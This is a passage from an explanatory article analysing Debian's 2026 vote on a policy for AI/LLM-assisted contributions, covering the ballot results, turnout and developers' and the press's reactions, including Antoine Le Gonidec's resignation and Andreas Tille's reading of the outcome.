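Mahinovs, by contrast, called the winning text "a very well-worded position statement" and agreed with its position that Debian's existing rules were enough if developers applied them consistently to all work. He also thought disclosure would help reviewers, so someone like him could rank Option 5 above Option 2 without wanting to hide AI use.

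Verhelst thought every proposal was partly true and partly false. He wanted a statement that allowed for change and credited Option 5 with recognising that the situation might improve, but Option 8 was closest to his own position. He did not publish his full ranking. He wrote only that he had eventually voted in a way he considered consistent with his opinion, and that it had not been easy.

Hertzog and Verhelst both disliked how companies build and run LLMs, but only Verhelst singled out the proposal that condemned those practices. Hertzog thought such a statement wouldn't influence policy-makers. Their disagreement was partly about what a Debian resolution is for, which a ranking of eight texts can't show.

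### What the ballots cannot show

The ballots are secret, so outsiders can't check whether support for a ban came mainly from people who review other people's work, or whether the voters who preferred Option 5 used AI themselves. Debian publishes anonymous ballots, which can show how many people ranked all four strict proposals above Option 5 or which complete rankings were most common, but not why people voted as they did. Some voters may have ranked a proposal below "None of the above" for tactical reasons.

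Turnout was about 41%, and 620 developers did not vote. If all of them had voted and taken a side between Options 5 and 7, at least 367 of them, or 59%, would have had to prefer the ban for it to overtake the winner. Only 36% of the actual voters who took a side did. Non-voters may have held such different views, but that would need an explanation. More votes could easily have changed the result between Options 2 and 6, where the margin was five.

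Ranks also don't show how strongly people feel. In the contest between Option 5 and Option 7, a voter with a slight preference counts as much as one who would leave Debian over the choice, however far apart they rank the two. The default option provides a rough measure, since ranking an option below it marks that option as unacceptable. On that measure, 192 voters found Option 7, the ban, unacceptable, and 126 found Option 5, the winning text, unacceptable. But a developer who finds an option unacceptable might grumble and comply, or might resign. Hertzog expected Debian to lose some people whichever way the vote went.

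## How developers responded to the result

Slashdot's *Debian Decides* quotes a mailing-list message in which Marc Haber, whose Option 5 had just won, called the resolution a "mess" and a warning for the future. He regretted "the loss of contributors", although he acknowledged that Debian would have lost some whichever side had won. He thought it was too early for a final decision and suggested that developers revisit the matter "in two years or so".

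Haber was not conceding that a ban would have held the project together. Hertzog had made a similar prediction before the count.

Lucas Nussbaum, a former project leader whose Option 2 came second, regretted that the winning text does not acknowledge "all the legitimate concerns around AI". He listed the environmental impact, uncertainty about copyright and licensing, the health of free software communities, and the strain that scrapers put on the open web. Option 5 discusses the uncertainty about copyright but not the other three concerns. Slashdot quotes his message without naming him, and *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* identifies him as the author.

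Nussbaum also said there was "a lot of work ahead of us" to accommodate the "very large minority" who had wanted Debian to ban AI or advise against it. By his figures, this minority was more than a third of the voters who took a side.

Debian could fairly easily supply the missing acknowledgement in a second position statement, which would need only a simple majority and could list the concerns without changing any rule. By Debian's count, most voters found Options 2 and 6 acceptable, and both mention such concerns. A statement like this would answer Nussbaum's objection but do little for people who don't want any AI-written work in Debian.

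### Antoine Le Gonidec's resignation

Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded Options 1, 3, 7 and 8, resigned a few hours after voting closed. According to a membership record published by Debian (2026), he applied at 06:29 on 29 August to become an emeritus developer, a retired member. Pierre-Elliott Bécue, who had written Option 4, approved the application at 11:10.

Le Gonidec first explained his decision on the developers' private mailing list, then posted the message publicly because he wanted people to know the consequences of the vote. He wrote that he could not support Debian's decision on LLM use and no longer wanted to be "seen as a part of Debian under these new rules". He considered LLMs a technology backed by fascists and called a neutral stance towards fascism "active collaboration". He did not expect any other developer to follow his example.

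He also called Option 5 the most pro-LLM proposal on the ballot. This fairly describes its practical effect, since Options 2 and 4 both attached more conditions to AI use, but Option 5 expressly declines to endorse the technology. He objected to neutrality itself, so adding Nussbaum's list of concerns to the text would probably not have kept him in the project.

The first reports named only one developer, Le Gonidec, as having resigned over the vote. Public resignations may understate how many people left, because developers often withdraw without telling anyone. Andreas Tille warned about this when he was project leader, according to heise's *Debian*, an article from earlier in 2026. He proposed that developers receive an automated email after six months of inactivity, asking them to confirm that they are still active, become emeritus or contact the team that looks for missing members. Monthly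 reminders would follow for another six months before the team tried to reach the person individually.

On that schedule, a developer who quietly stopped work on the day of the result would receive the first email at the end of February 2027. The team would not try to contact them individually until about August 2027. Even then, the developer might not mention the vote as a reason for stopping.

Linuxiac's *113 Void Linux Packages Orphaned Following AI Policy Dispute* (2026) reported on 15 September that a contributor to Void Linux had stepped away after a dispute over AI-generated content, leaving 113 packages without a maintainer. Void is not based on Debian, and nothing connects that dispute with Debian's vote. The effect of a quiet departure from Debian can be hard to see because, as Tille noted in *Making Things Happen in Debian* (2026), it is difficult to tell whether a package has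 lost its maintainer or simply needs no work.

### Joey Hess on what Debian might become

Joey Hess had left Debian twelve years earlier and had no vote. He wrote his response before the result came out and published it afterwards, adding that he had expected the outcome. He wrote that if he had still been a developer, he was sure he would be leaving soon.

His reasons for leaving the first time help explain why. He thought Debian had become "too slow to turn" after years of decisions that were each reasonable but added a little friction. He feared LLMs would make this worse, because nobody would have a reason to simplify anything.

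Hess gave the example that even after his work on debhelper, his packaging tools, Debian's build files still contained three lines of unnecessary boilerplate, only to satisfy what he considered a legalistic reading of a policy document. Removing them would have saved effort across many thousands of packages, but he found that this was already impossible.

The example shows that Debian could resist simplification long before LLMs existed. Hess could answer that people who have to write boilerplate by hand at least have a reason to keep complaining about it. But LLMs could also make reform easier, because a developer could use one to update thousands of old packages after discussing the plan with the project. The slides for Tille's talk show that developers were still moving packages to the short build files in 2026 and had removed cdbs, an older set of packaging tools, from unstable. It is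 unclear from either development whether the simplification will continue once most packagers use LLMs.

Hess, posting as see shy jo, cited a message as evidence that an LLM had contributed to the winning text. The message dates from July, so developers could have known about it before they voted.

Hess objected more to the decision than to the people who made it. He respected that Debian faced "a choice that may have no right answer", and expected to keep using the system occasionally while exploring others.

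### Andreas Tille's reading of the vote

Tille came closest to publicly welcoming the result. He summarized it the day it came out, 29 August, in a talk in Winterthur, Switzerland, about his time as project leader. He called it a "clear rejection of an LLM ban" and wrote that developers preferred "responsible neutrality" to further restrictions or an explicit recommendation to avoid LLMs.

Tille supported this by noting that Options 2, 4 and 6, which he classed as permissive, had defeated all the non-permissive proposals. The official count agrees, but only if Option 6 is classed as permissive. Option 6 encourages contributors to avoid generative AI where practical, as does Option 8, which he classed as non-permissive. If Option 6 is instead grouped with the proposals that discourage AI, his claim no longer holds, because Option 6 beat the permissive Option 4.

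The word "rejection" also needs some qualification. Voters clearly preferred Option 5 to the ban in Option 7, but slightly more of them found the ban acceptable than unacceptable.

Tille had a practical interest in the outcome because he uses LLMs to write to people. He described them as a "tool for clarity, not a ghostwriter". He drafts a message himself, explains the situation and his goals to the model, has it refine the draft, and reviews the result. This helps him communicate in a foreign language and across cultures, control his emotions, and stay on topic. He also uses LLMs to get a neutral interpretation of ambiguous replies.

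Option 3 would have forbidden Tille to use a model to refine messages he had drafted, unless moderators made an exception. Option 7 also covered messages and, read literally, would have ruled out the refined text. Under Option 5 he can continue, and Debian only encourages him to mention that he used a model.

His method is close to the one Stefano Zacchiroli defended in 2024. One limit, which Tille's slides do not address, is that a colleague who receives a calm, well-organised message can't tell whether Tille or the model wrote the draft, and has to trust him.

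Tille had seconded both Option 2 and the climate statement in Option 8, so his support for the result was not simple enthusiasm for AI. Other developers who liked the winning text had less reason to write about it afterwards than those who were disappointed. Mahinovs, for example, had already praised it a week before the result. The 281 voters who ranked Option 5 above "None of the above" are better evidence of how widely developers accepted it than the number of posts welcoming it.

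### Reactions from users and the press

Users were divided as well. It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* reported on 30 August that some of the site's followers on X were fine with the decision, while others called Debian names such as "Slopian" and a few talked about switching to BSD, a separate family of free operating systems.

In his article, Abhishek Prakash predicted that AI-assisted coding would become normal whether people liked it or not. He argued that young developers will rely heavily on these tools, so projects that refuse them will eventually struggle to find contributors. He compared this with the Linux kernel's growing use of Rust, a newer programming language that younger developers find more comfortable than C.

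The comparison is imperfect because a newcomer who writes Rust still has to learn how the program works, whereas opponents of AI worry that newcomers who rely on LLMs will skip that step. Prakash shared part of this worry, since he wanted programmers to steer the tools rather than blindly hand over control.

He also expected Debian's decision to set a precedent for other projects, though some had already chosen differently. According to It's FOSS, Oracle does not allow AI-generated contributions to OpenJDK, the free version of the Java platform, and the Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted patches only if contributors tag them. A Debian developer who uses an LLM to fix a kernel bug would therefore have to tag the patch when submitting it to the kernel developers, but would not have to disclose the LLM's help in the Debian package.

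On Slashdot, one commenter asked whether Debian had a plan in case AI-generated code turned out to infringe copyright. Another replied that Debian writes very little of the code it ships, mostly build, packaging and configuration files, so legal trouble would probably affect individual packages. That assessment is reasonable for a small program but too optimistic for the kernel, which Debian distributes and can't easily replace.

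Several commenters wanted Debian to follow GCC, which declines longer contributions containing LLM-generated content. When somebody asked how GCC could detect such code, another commenter replied that the rule matters even without detection because it makes contributors liable and warns them clearly. A court might not agree about liability. Option 5 also makes contributors responsible for the legal acceptability of their work, but it gives them less warning because it leaves them to judge what they can reasonably justify.

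### Debian's practice since the vote

There is little documentation of how Debian has applied the policy since August. It is unclear whether packaging teams have adopted their own AI rules, whether anyone has written guidance on disclosure, or whether distributions based on Debian have responded.

Help Net Security expected little to change. Its 31 August report said that people who rebuild Debian's source code for their own systems still have only the changes themselves to examine, as they did a year earlier. A distribution based on Debian could therefore ban AI in its own work but could not reliably filter AI-generated material out of what it inherits, because Debian's contributors don't have to label it.

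Teams within Debian have more control because they can refuse patches, a freedom Hertzog had wanted the project to confirm. But other developers can upload changes to packages they don't maintain, and Tille had wanted to make that easier. In his talk, he called strict package ownership "historically sensible, increasingly a source of friction" and listed loosening it among the things he had failed to change.

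He mentioned a suggestion to open every package to changes from other developers unless it contained a file named `dont_touch_my_package`. For a maintainer who objected only to AI-assisted work, adding the file would have discouraged all outside help, including fixes written without AI, while leaving it out would have invited changes that might have come from an LLM. Accommodating Nussbaum's large minority could therefore conflict with Tille's wish for more collaboration, unless contributors voluntarily disclosed their AI use.

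### Calls to revisit the question

On Haber's two-year timeline, the question would come back in about August 2028. Option 5 sets no review date, whereas GCC has committed to reviewing its rules by the start of 2027. Any Debian developer can propose a new resolution before either date.

Another participant in the mailing-list discussion, whom Slashdot quotes without naming, suggested that Debian distinguish in its next debate between LLMs that run on a developer's own computer and those that run in the cloud. The writer expected local models to become a real alternative, which would give people much better control over the training data and how free the model is.

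Nussbaum had raised a similar distinction in February. It would help with confidentiality and reduce Debian's dependence on commercial services, which was one of the dangers Hess had described.

A rule based on where a model runs would not settle the dispute over training data, including how it is licensed. People can download and run a model without knowing what its maker trained it on, and the maker may have overloaded other people's websites to collect that material. Developers who want to choose a model for its training data need a maker that documents its sources. Haber himself had doubted that a model trained only on suitably licensed material would be nearly as useful.
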